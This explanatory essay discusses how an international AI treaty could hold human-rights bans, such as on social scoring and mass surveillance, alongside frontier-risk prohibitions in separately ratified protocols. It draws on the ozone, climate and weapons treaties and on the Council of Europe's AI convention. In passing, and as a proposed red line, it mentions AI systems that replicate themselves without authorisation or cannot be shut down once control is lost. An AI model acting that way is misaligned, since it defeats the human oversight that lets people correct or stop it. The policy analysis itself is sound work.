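# One AI treaty with separate protocols: designing a framework convention for human-rights bans and frontier-risk prohibitions

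## What framework conventions and protocols are, and the two kinds of AI prohibition

A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves the detailed rules to protocols. A protocol is a treaty attached to the framework, and it binds only the states that separately agree to it. Governments have used this form mainly for environmental problems, such as ozone depletion and climate change, but also for weapons. Some lawyers and policy researchers now propose it for artificial intelligence, where there are calls for two kinds of prohibition. One would cover uses of AI that violate human rights, such as mass surveillance, and the other would cover the development of very powerful systems that their makers may be unable to control. Can one treaty hold both kinds of prohibition if states ratify each separately?

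Separate ratification would let a government that supports one ban and opposes the other join the framework and ratify only the protocol it supports. If a single text contained both bans, that government would have to accept both or stay out. But if hardly any state ratified both protocols, the shared framework would serve little purpose.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

No world legislature can impose rules on states, so a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a book chapter on the prospects for an AI framework convention, Villalobos and Maas start from the standard legal definition of a treaty: a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A "protocol" therefore has the same legal force as a "convention" or a "pact".

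States consent to a treaty in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text. Governments then sign it, which signals that they intend to join but does not usually oblige them to follow its rules. A state formally agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after its parliament or another domestic body has approved it. A state that missed the period for signing can accede, which has the same effect as ratification in one step. The rules bind nobody until the treaty enters into force, which happens once the conditions written into it are met, often a set number of ratifications. The states that have ratified it are then its parties.

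These stages can be years apart. Negotiators finished *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* in March 1985, and it entered into force in September 1988. Some states never take the second step. Egypt signed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on 10 April 1981, the first day it could, but the UN disarmament office's list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, still showed it as only a signatory.

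A protocol goes through the same stages again. A state that joins the framework must consent separately to each protocol it wants to join, so two protocols under one framework can have different members.

### Aims, duties and institutions

International law has no official definition of a framework convention. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dates from 1969, before the form was established, and has no special rules for it. Most writers use a description based largely on the work of the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück. Villalobos and Maas, who draw on her work throughout, say that a framework convention normally contains at least three types of clause.

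The first type sets the aims of the framework and everything later attached to it. The UN climate convention, for instance, aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The second type lays down general duties, typically to take "measures" or "steps" towards those aims, alone or with other states. These duties are vague, but they legally bind the parties as soon as the framework enters into force. The third type creates institutions, namely a conference of the parties, which meets regularly to take decisions, and a secretariat for administration. The article headings of the *Vienna Convention for the protection of the ozone layer* follow this pattern closely. Article 2 covers general obligations, Article 6 the conference of the parties and Article 7 the secretariat. Article 8 then provides for the adoption of protocols.

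That last article reflects the form's distinguishing feature, its two-step method. States first agree on a framework whose obligations they deliberately leave underspecified. Then they negotiate protocols that turn these general duties into specific ones, with targets, dates and means of enforcement. The case for waiting is that early agreement on principles is politically easier, and that negotiators will know more about the problem by the time they write the details. This has some appeal for AI, because its abilities and risks are so uncertain.

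The second step can also happen at the same time as the first. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, allows for detailed agreements made alongside the framework or after it, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons came with three protocols from the start. Under a definition quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022), an essay on business and human rights, the parties can also leave the details to national legislation. A treaty's title is thus a poor guide to its structure, and this applies to the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights, which is also called a "framework convention".

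A stand-alone treaty, by contrast, regulates one part of a larger problem in detail, as states understand it at the time, and sets up no procedure for further agreements. Villalobos and Maas call this the "piecemeal" approach. They concede that it has often produced stronger rules, above all for weapons of mass destruction, where treaties tend to contain specific obligations and robust means of enforcing them. But multilateral treaties are notoriously hard to amend, so a rushed text on AI could leave states with outdated rules for decades.

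The problem with framework conventions is more often delay. The Convention on Biological Diversity had been in force for ten years before its first protocol took effect, and for twenty-one before its second did. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention. Villalobos and Maas report Matz-Lück's explanation that states that settle for a framework are often already deadlocked, and remain so when they turn to the protocols. Long delays are not inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol on ozone entered into force only four months after the Vienna Convention. But Matz-Lück also cautions that frameworks and protocols are ordinary treaties under ordinary treaty law, and are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other treaties.

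A framework convention also differs from a declaration, which creates no legal obligation. The two are easily confused because both can sound equally general. Most international texts on AI so far are non-binding, including the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. Legal force doesn't depend on how specific a text is. Article 2 of the ozone convention binds every party, although it is more general than UNESCO's fairly specific text on surveillance.

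### Three existing regimes

Three regimes serve as models for an AI framework because each combined a framework with protocols and each turned out differently.

| Regime | Subject | Framework agreed | Main protocols | Parties to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately | 1980 | Undetectable fragments, mines, incendiary weapons (all 1980); blinding lasers (1995); explosive remnants of war (2003) | 128 (March 2025) |
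| Vienna Convention | Protection of the ozone layer | 1985 | Montreal Protocol (1987) | 198 |
| UN climate convention | Climate change | 1992 | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Almost 200 (November 2026) |

In the weapons convention, the prohibitions are in the protocols, each of which covers one class of weapon. The protocols have different memberships. By UNODA's count, 121 states have accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments and 99 have accepted the one on explosive remnants of war.

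The Vienna Convention set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. According to the *vienna convention* page on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, the two together have cut consumption of the controlled substances by over 97 percent. Nearly every state has joined both.

The climate convention's Kyoto Protocol obliged only developed states to limit or reduce their emissions, and its first period ran from 2008 to 2012 (Morgenstern, *One, Two or One and a Half Protocols?*, 2009). The Paris Agreement of 2015 has since become the regime's main instrument. The convention has "almost 200 Parties", according to the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell (UNFCCC, *These are crucial days ahead for climate cooperation*, 2026). They still include the United States, which is due to leave the convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement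 Return at COP31*, 2026).

### Bans on uses and bans on development

A rights prohibition forbids certain uses of AI because of what they do to people. One example is social scoring, in which a public authority rates residents on their behaviour and treats them better or worse accordingly. Another is indiscriminate biometric surveillance, in which cameras and software identify everyone who passes by, not only suspects. A third is AI that manipulates children or other vulnerable people. Such bans restrain mostly governments, along with the companies and agencies that deploy AI systems, whether or not they built them.

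These bans apply to how an AI system is used. Unlocking your own phone with a face-recognition model doesn't break them, but a police force would break them by running the same model on everyone who crosses a public square. An inspector therefore could not tell from the model alone whether anyone had broken a ban. The harm is to the privacy, equal treatment and freedom of particular people, who usually live under the government that operates or permits the system.

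A frontier prohibition forbids making or releasing some of the most capable models of the day, called frontier models. It might prohibit training a model with more than a certain amount of compute (the total calculation used in training) unless an authority has approved, or deploying any system that people cannot reliably shut down. Villalobos and Maas suggest bans on developing or deploying highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), or that many people could easily misuse. Such rules restrain few developers, because training at this scale takes enormous computing resources.

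Frontier bans apply earlier, at training and at release. A rule that applied only after a harmful use could come too late, since a finished model can be copied or stolen, and its developer can run it internally without releasing it. These bans are meant to prevent very large-scale harms, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help or a system that escapes human control, and borders would offer little protection against either.

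This contrast has exceptions, since governments train models too, and a company that deploys somebody else's system could fail to keep it under control. But the difference in how far the harm reaches also affects treaty design. A state that bans social scoring protects its own residents even if no other state follows, whereas one that stops large training runs gains much less if a rival carries on, and may fall behind that rival in commerce and defence. Lawyers similarly distinguish law-making treaties, whose duties hold whatever the other parties do, from interdependent ones, in which each party's performance depends on that of the rest. Villalobos and Maas place framework conventions among the law-making treaties. That suits rights bans well but frontier bans less well, because governments will probably want some assurance about their competitors before they accept a frontier ban. A frontier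 protocol would have to supply that assurance through its own terms.

### One list of red lines

Campaigners already put both kinds of prohibition on one list. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared in September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. The campaign defines "red lines" as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed the call.

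The campaign's examples are either uses or behaviours of AI. The uses include mass surveillance and social scoring, hidden or manipulative interactions with minors, AI systems that pass as human, lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the delegation of nuclear launch decisions to AI. The behaviours include those of systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or cannot be immediately terminated once control is lost.

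This division only roughly matches the one between rights bans and frontier bans. Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons are uses, but they are military matters and would fit badly in a human-rights protocol. Another entry would prohibit deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations, so it depends on both what the system can do and how someone uses it. The examples do not include a limit on training compute. The organisers define dangerous systems by their capabilities, whereas a compute limit uses the size of the training run as a stand-in for capability.

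The joint list is weaker evidence of support than the signatures suggest. Its examples come from the campaign's FAQ, which carries a warning that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views, and the organisers endorse no specific red line. The text that people signed does mention "systematic human rights violations" alongside engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, so the signatories accepted at least that both kinds of harm belong in one appeal. The emphasis seems to have shifted since then. The organisers report that the same six risk domains came up independently at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The six do not include mass surveillance or social scoring, the most plainly rights-based items among the examples.

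Campaigners and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, have both made this pairing. Türk called for international red lines and warned of existential risk in a single speech to the Human Rights Council, which Stanciuc (2026) reported that September in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an agreement on red lines that would be operational and robustly enforced by the end of 2026. The organisers sketched a more modest route, through the AI summit in India in February and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July, to either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them by the end of the year. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would at most have started negotiating a treaty by the deadline.

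With less than a month to go, governments have no such agreement and seem unlikely to reach one in time. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked them to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), which moves the target to late 2027. Such a framework would not have to be a treaty. The closest governments have come to the coalition the campaign hoped for is a joint statement of September 2026, in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier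 AI control call*, 2026). The statement is a declaration and concerns the frontier half of the list.

### The sample convention

A made-up treaty helps to test how the two halves might fit together. The sample convention is a framework convention on AI, open to all states, with the usual aims, general duties and institutions, plus two protocols. The rights protocol bans social scoring by public authorities, indiscriminate biometric mass surveillance and AI that manipulates vulnerable people. The frontier protocol bans deploying systems that cannot reliably be shut down and training above an agreed compute level without approval. States ratify each protocol separately, and each has its own members and its own verification, meaning checks on whether parties keep their obligations. The drafter must first decide which rules belong in the framework, where they would bind every party, and which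 belong in the protocols.

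## Dividing the rules between the framework and its protocols

If the sample convention's framework itself contained the bans, any government that objected to even one of them would stay out. But a framework that contained almost no rules would be easy to join and would achieve little. The drafter also has to decide whether the protocols open for signature together with the framework or years later.

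### Three ways to start

A UN conference adopted the weapons convention and its first three protocols on 10 October 1980, and all four took effect on 2 December 1983. The framework covers, among other things, which conflicts the rules apply to, how states join, and how they can add protocols on other weapons.

The drawback is that negotiators can attach only the protocols they have already agreed on at the start, and those tend to be the easy ones. One of the three protocols bans weapons that wound with fragments invisible to X-rays, which hardly any army used. The early start didn't speed up later work either. The protocol on blinding lasers came fifteen years after the framework, and the one on explosive remnants of war came twenty-three years after it.

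Several governments drafting the ozone convention wanted to adopt a protocol with it on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in aerosols and refrigerators, but the negotiators could not agree on one. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for cuts in aerosol use, which they had mostly made already. The European Community, whose factories were running well below capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity. So in March 1985 governments adopted the framework alone, with a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks and convene a conference on a protocol in 1987 if possible. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

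The 1992 climate convention had no protocol and set no date for one. Developed countries accepted a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, and the parties agreed to review at their first conference whether this aim was adequate. At that conference, held in Berlin in 1995, they decided it was not and gave themselves until 1997 to negotiate something stronger, which became the Kyoto Protocol.

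| Regime | Gap between framework and first protocol, by date of agreement | The same gap, by entry into force | From agreement on the framework to a protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None (October 1980) | None (December 1983) | 3 years 2 months |
| Ozone | 2 years 6 months (March 1985 to September 1987) | Under 4 months (September 1988 to January 1989) | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate | 5 years 7 months (May 1992 to December 1997) | 10 years 11 months (March 1994 to February 2005) | 12 years 9 months |

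The gap between entry-into-force dates makes the ozone regime look faster than it was, because the framework itself took three and a half years to enter into force and the protocol followed soon after. The last column is more useful to a drafter because it shows the time until specific rules bound anyone. By that measure, the weapons convention was only about seven months faster than the ozone convention, even though it had its protocols ready and the ozone convention did not. Starting without a protocol therefore need not delay binding rules by much. The climate regime, however, took more than three times as long as either.

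### Whether deadlines shorten the wait

Villalobos and Maas take seriously the standard objection that frameworks postpone the duties that matter. A framework's general duties set a minimum that ambitious governments can exceed, but others will treat it as all that is expected of them. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames three decades of slow emission cuts on the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations. Governments might have less time to act on AI than on climate change, because AI's risks could be more immediate or harder to repair.

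They reply that an AI framework could list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with a set period for negotiating each one, and leave room for subjects that nobody foresaw. Most frameworks don't specify which protocols should follow.

The ozone and climate cases give this some support, because both sets of negotiators met their target year. But these are only two cases, and the ozone talks were also helped by the small number of companies making CFCs and by the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists reported in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the framework. Even if a deadline gets governments to negotiate, it can't oblige them to agree or their parliaments to ratify. Negotiators finished the climate protocol's text by the Berlin deadline, but it then took more than seven years to enter into force, partly because it needed ratifications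 from countries with a large share of developed-country emissions.

The choice of who must meet the deadline also affects how soon work can begin. Villalobos and Maas would have the conference of the parties organise the negotiations, but a framework has no parties until it enters into force. The climate convention lost almost three years this way between its adoption and the Berlin conference. The ozone resolution gave the job to an existing organisation, so work could continue at once, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention took effect. For the sample convention, a resolution alongside the treaty would be quicker than an article inside it.

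### Two treaties under negotiation

The United Nations is now trying a mixture of these methods for tax. The process began with a committee that met three times in 2024 and agreed terms of reference that August (*Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, 2025). The General Assembly then adopted those terms in resolution 79/235 and set up a second committee to draft a framework convention and two "early protocols", with at least three substantive sessions a year from 2025 to 2027. Governments therefore fixed the number of protocols and the timetable before anyone had drafted an article. According to the IISD guide *Inside the UN Tax Convention Negotiations*, the second committee settled the protocols' subjects at its first meeting, in February 2025: cross-border services, and the prevention and resolution of tax disputes.

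The talks appear to be on schedule so far. By the fifth round, in August 2026, delegates had draft text for the convention and both protocols. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* describes that round as the halfway mark. The sixth round opened in Nairobi on 30 November and is due to last two weeks, according to the *UN tax convention* live blog from Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. The committee plans to submit all three texts to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to the tax news service RegFollower. Being on schedule at the halfway mark does not show that drafting in parallel works, or that states will ratify the texts.

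The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows the risk of making a treaty depend on an unfinished annex. The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, but governments can't sign it until the Assembly also adopts the annex. The annex would set up a system for quickly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic data in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing it, and the target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

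*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a September round in which delegates were still discussing such basic questions as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a state must do on finding one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. A few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But one of the agreement's original architects warned the same month that delay could endanger the process (*Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, Health Policy Watch, 2026).

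Both sides may be right about the annex, but the rest of the agreement has to wait for it either way, because an annex is part of its treaty. If governments had used a protocol instead, they could have opened the main agreement for signature and settled the pathogen system later. But many developing countries regard access to vaccines as the main benefit of joining, and they would have lost their leverage if the rest had gone ahead first. An AI framework would face similar pressure from any government that wants one of the protocols much more than the other. If the framework had to wait for both, the slower negotiation, very probably the one on frontier risks, would delay everything.

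### How a framework's principles constrain its protocols

The climate convention shows that a framework's general principles can determine which countries a later protocol will bind, even though those principles seem safe because they require nothing specific.

Under Article 3 of that convention, parties should protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. An annex lists the developed countries, essentially the 1992 members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the formerly communist states of Europe, but not China, India or Brazil.

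In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate a protocol that kept this division. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, called for stronger commitments from the listed countries and ruled out any new commitments for the rest. In July 1997, before the negotiations had finished, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a protocol limiting developed countries' emissions unless it also set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Senate also opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the US economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The negotiators in Kyoto kept to the Berlin Mandate anyway. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and the United States never joined.

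The parties were legally free to choose another division for Kyoto, but the principle strengthened developing countries' position in the negotiations. They had joined the framework on these terms, and could point to a text that every party had ratified whenever somebody proposed to reopen it. The Senate itself had approved that text in 1992, when the principle still seemed to have no practical consequences. Governments did not soften the division until the Paris Agreement of 2015, which had every party set its own national target.

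A similar principle for AI would appeal to most states, which have no frontier developers and want access to the technology. Villalobos and Maas think that without a framework there could be two rival treaties, one on model safety among the United States and its allies and another, perhaps led by China, that stresses sharing benefits. They suggest bridging the two with vague shared obligations, including broad commitments on benefit-sharing. This may be the only way to get both groups to join, but the wording would need care. If the framework said that rich countries should act first, China could claim the exemption it had under Kyoto, and the United States would be unlikely to join a frontier protocol that exempted China's developers.

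Burden-sharing belongs in the protocols because the rights protocol does not need to divide countries into groups with different duties. A poor state can stop its police from scanning crowds as cheaply as a rich one can. The frontier protocol can attach its duties to training above a certain amount of compute, so that they fall on whichever countries have the developers and there is no list of countries to keep up to date.

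### Two proposals for an AI framework

Nobody has proposed exactly the sample convention, but two detailed proposals come close, and they disagree about where the prohibitions should go.

Villalobos and Maas would put some of the rules in the framework itself. In their "hybrid" convention, the main treaty would contain firm, detailed duties where states already agree, and vague commitments for later protocols to develop where they don't. They take their precedent from Matz-Lück, who points to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. It regulates the transport of waste across borders in detail but left liability for damage to a protocol. How much detail each subject gets would depend on political will and technical certainty.

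The treaty would have a very wide scope. It could prohibit some types or uses of AI, build scientific consensus, harmonise safety standards, share benefits, organise joint research and prepare for emergencies. An existing or new institution would begin checking compliance immediately. If states would not accept that, the framework could set up a basic compliance system, which the conference of the parties could develop later without a further protocol. To encourage states to join, parties could make access to their markets, or to certain benefits of AI, conditional on compliance, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime makes access to civilian technology conditional on restraint.

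The weak point is how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas cite two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, in which states endorsed AI that respects human rights, benefits everyone and is "safe, secure and trustworthy". These endorsements don't imply any prohibition. As evidence of a growing view that some AI should be banned outright, they cite a study of American and Chinese views on extreme risks, a 2017 open letter on autonomous weapons, and the prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. Of these, only the AI Act contains bans that governments have adopted, and they are human-rights bans, such as the one on social scoring. But the possible red lines that Villalobos and Maas would build on this agreement are mostly frontier-risk bans.

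Even with better evidence, putting prohibitions in the framework would defeat the purpose of separate ratification. The hybrid method is more useful for duties that a government could accept regardless of which protocol it prefers, such as reporting serious incidents.

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) leave the prohibitions to protocols. Their framework would contain an objective ("beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity), principles and a conference of the parties. They advise leaving other institutions to the protocols so that the framework can be agreed quickly. They sketch nine possible protocols and note that some might work better as separate treaties.

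| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | A. Access to safe AI tools and skills; B. AI for global public goods; C. Fair sharing of gains in productivity |
| Reduce global risks | D. Public safety, including weaponisation and loss of control; E. Concentration of power over AI; F. Highly persuasive AI and freedom of thought; G. Military use |
| Decide together | H. Legitimate decisions about future AI that affects everyone; I. Global reflection on the possible emergence of sentient AI and of AI that matches humans at most or all mental tasks |

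None of the nine protocols is about human rights as such. Protocol F would overlap with the sample convention's ban on manipulation, but no protocol covers social scoring, and mass surveillance appears only among the risks that the paper surveys. The paper focuses on challenges that no state can handle alone, so it mostly leaves out harms that a government inflicts on its own residents. A drafter who wants both human-rights bans and frontier-risk prohibitions has to add the rights protocol.

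Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with D for three reasons. The possible harm is the greatest, with millions or even billions of deaths, and it might be only a few years away. Agreement on safety may also be somewhat easier than on other subjects, since every society wants to avoid catastrophe. This last reason is the most doubtful, because a state can want to avoid a catastrophe and still refuse to stop its own developers while a rival's carry on. The one binding international treaty on AI and human rights also came before any on AI safety.

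Their safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

- Negligible risk: no common international restrictions, though governments may add their own.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities can issue under common standards. These could include outside safety evaluations and security good enough to stop determined thieves from copying the model.
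- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, so that companies and countries don't cut corners in a race.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable would be a political question, and estimating how much risk a given system poses would be a scientific one. The proposal follows the example of nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI system nearly that precisely, so the proposal is for regulators to take a reasonable range of estimates and act on the most cautious ones. This would also give developers a reason to improve the measurements.

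Five bodies would run the system: a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, the joint laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. A core group of states could start the protocol, but it should eventually apply everywhere. Each party would commit not to allow an unacceptably dangerous system anywhere under its effective control, and to cooperate with verification.

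The sample convention's frontier protocol is much smaller and has no joint laboratory. Its ban on systems that cannot reliably be shut down corresponds to the top tier, and its rule against training above a compute level without approval resembles licensing. But both designs place the body that approves or refuses a system inside the protocol, which seems right, because a state that has not accepted the limits should have no vote on how the body applies them. Scientific advice, by contrast, binds nobody, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect that the bodies in their design could serve other protocols too, so a shared panel can go in the framework.

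### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, already has a framework convention on AI and human rights, which it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. If a protocol on frontier risks could be added to that convention, a new framework convention might be unnecessary.

The convention contains no ban. Article 16(4) only requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible, a party could consider social scoring, conclude that its own version is acceptable, and comply in full. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025), an introduction to the published text by a participant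 in the drafting, describes the convention as recognising the need to prohibit certain systems, which suggests a stronger provision than Article 16(4). The preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but creates no duty of its own.

Article 3 then narrows the scope:

- National defence is outside the convention.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions.
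- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but for other private actors each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures".

Three prospective parties have already made that choice differently. In their declarations, Norway opted to apply the principles directly, the EU said it would apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Dutch government's treaty register reproduces all three declarations (Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

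More than two years after opening for signature, the convention still isn't in force. It has 21 signatories, namely the EU and 20 states, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Rotenberg's figure of 37 for January 2025 is higher because it counts each of the EU's 27 members. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe (2026)). The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's "first Party", but strictly there are no parties yet. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. In late October 2026 the Treaty Database still showed only one ratification. Even if four more states had ratified at once, the convention could not have entered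 into force before February 2027, because it takes effect only after a further three months. Switzerland is discussing ratification.

The convention does not forbid a frontier protocol. Its preamble says that "further instruments" may supplement it, and Article 23 has the parties consult on "possible supplementation". It has no article on adopting protocols, but neither does the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. That convention has a similar consultation clause, and governments have since added two protocols to it, on racist material and on electronic evidence. A protocol would also avoid the AI convention's amendment rule, under which every party must accept a change before it takes effect.

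The subject matter is a bigger obstacle to a frontier protocol. The convention aims to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters' explanatory report, reproduced on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, says that the convention is not meant to regulate AI technology as such, and limits its purpose to matters within the Council of Europe's mandate. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a government that disliked a frontier protocol would quote it. Supporters could answer that a system beyond human control threatens the right to life. They would still have to explain why a protocol should prohibit training runs when the parent treaty excludes defence and nearly all research and development.

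Membership is the other obstacle. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Israel and Japan, took part in the drafting and may sign. China and India did not take part and could join only by invitation, once the convention is in force and if its parties consent unanimously. This would put a frontier protocol at a disadvantage from the start, because any existing party could block China from joining.

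A rights protocol would fit the convention much better. It could turn the duty to assess bans into actual bans for the states that wanted them. The national security exemption would soon become an obstacle, though, because governments usually justify mass surveillance on those grounds. The convention is too narrow to cover both the human-rights bans and the frontier-risk prohibitions.

### The sample convention's table of contents

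The sample convention therefore starts as a new treaty. Its prohibitions are all in the protocols, and the framework contains only provisions that a government could accept whichever protocol it prefers.

| Clause | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aims: AI that respects human rights and stays under human control | Framework, Article 1 | Both protocols need a basis in the parent treaty, which a frontier protocol would lack under the Council of Europe's convention |
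| General duties: take measures towards both aims and cooperate on access to safe AI | Framework, Article 2 | States without frontier developers get a reason to join, and no principle says which countries must act first |
| Firm duties: name a contact point, report serious AI incidents, report on measures taken | Framework, Article 3 | This is the useful part of the hybrid method, since these duties commit nobody to either set of bans |
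| Conference of the parties, secretariat and scientific panel | Framework, Article 4 | Both protocols can use them, and the panel only advises |
| Power to adopt further protocols | Framework, Article 5 | Later subjects, such as benefit-sharing, will not need a new parent treaty |
| Bans on social scoring, mass surveillance and manipulation | Rights protocol | Some governments will accept these and reject limits on development |
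| Bans on unapproved training above the compute level and on systems that cannot reliably be shut down | Frontier protocol | Other governments will want these and reject limits on surveillance |
| Definitions, exemptions, burden-sharing and verification | Each protocol | The two sets of bans need different ones |
| Approval of large training runs | Frontier protocol | Only states that accept the limits should decide how to apply them |
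| Timetable for unfinished protocols | Resolution adopted with the framework | Work can begin before the framework has any parties |

The exemptions matter most in this arrangement. The Council of Europe put its defence exemption in the main treaty, so it applies to every rule. If the sample convention did the same, a government could train a model of any size by calling it a military project. Some states will refuse a rights protocol that has no national security exemption. If each protocol has its own exemption clause, negotiators can debate that exemption without weakening the frontier protocol.

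Both protocols are meant to open for signature on the same day as the framework, but neither can delay it. If one is unfinished, the framework opens without it, and under the resolution, the existing negotiating committee must complete the text within two years, slightly less time than the ozone negotiators needed. Opening the framework first gives up the leverage that developing countries have kept in the pandemic talks, and a government that cares only about the frontier protocol might refuse to sign the framework until it has seen that protocol's text.

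## Deciding who may join each protocol and when it takes effect

Even if states ratify each protocol separately, the drafter must still decide whether the sample convention lets a state join the framework without either protocol or requires every state to accept some minimum. The convention also needs a rule for when each protocol takes effect. For the frontier protocol, which states have ratified by then matters more than how many.

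### Rules for joining

The ozone and climate conventions both open their protocols only to parties to the convention. Under Article 16 of the ozone convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), a state must join the convention before it joins a protocol or at the same time. Article 17 of the climate convention, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, reads: "Only Parties to the Convention may be Parties to a protocol." The rule makes sense because a protocol relies on the convention's secretariat, meetings and general duties.

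A state can join either convention without joining any of its protocols, as the United States did with the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Under both conventions, only the parties to a protocol make decisions under it, so the United States could attend Kyoto's meetings but not vote.

The weapons convention is stricter. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state that joins must accept "any two or more of these Protocols". It can add others at any time afterwards. UNODA gives these counts for March 2025, when the convention had 128 parties:

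| Protocol | Subject | Parties | Share of the convention's parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Undetectable fragments | 121 | 95% |
| II | Mines and booby traps, 1980 text | 96 | 75% |
| II, as amended in 1996 | The same, with stricter rules | 107 | 84% |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 117 | 91% |
| IV | Blinding lasers | 111 | 87% |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 99 | 77% |

The requirement to accept at least two protocols has little effect on these numbers. Even leaving out both versions of Protocol II, the parties have accepted an average of 3.5 protocols each, or 448 in total. A state that wants to do as little as possible can accept the undemanding Protocol I and one other. Later protocols also count towards the minimum. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists eight states, including South Korea,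 Senegal and Türkiye, that have accepted only one of the original three protocols, so they must have met the minimum with a later one.

The optional part did let some military powers join early and accept more protocols later. When the United States signed in 1982, it expressly reserved the option to choose among the protocols. It ratified in 1995 with Protocols I and II and accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons in January 2009. France ratified in 1988 and accepted the same protocol in 2002. Both countries waited about fourteen years, which is a long time for AI, but a rule requiring all three protocols might have kept them out altogether.

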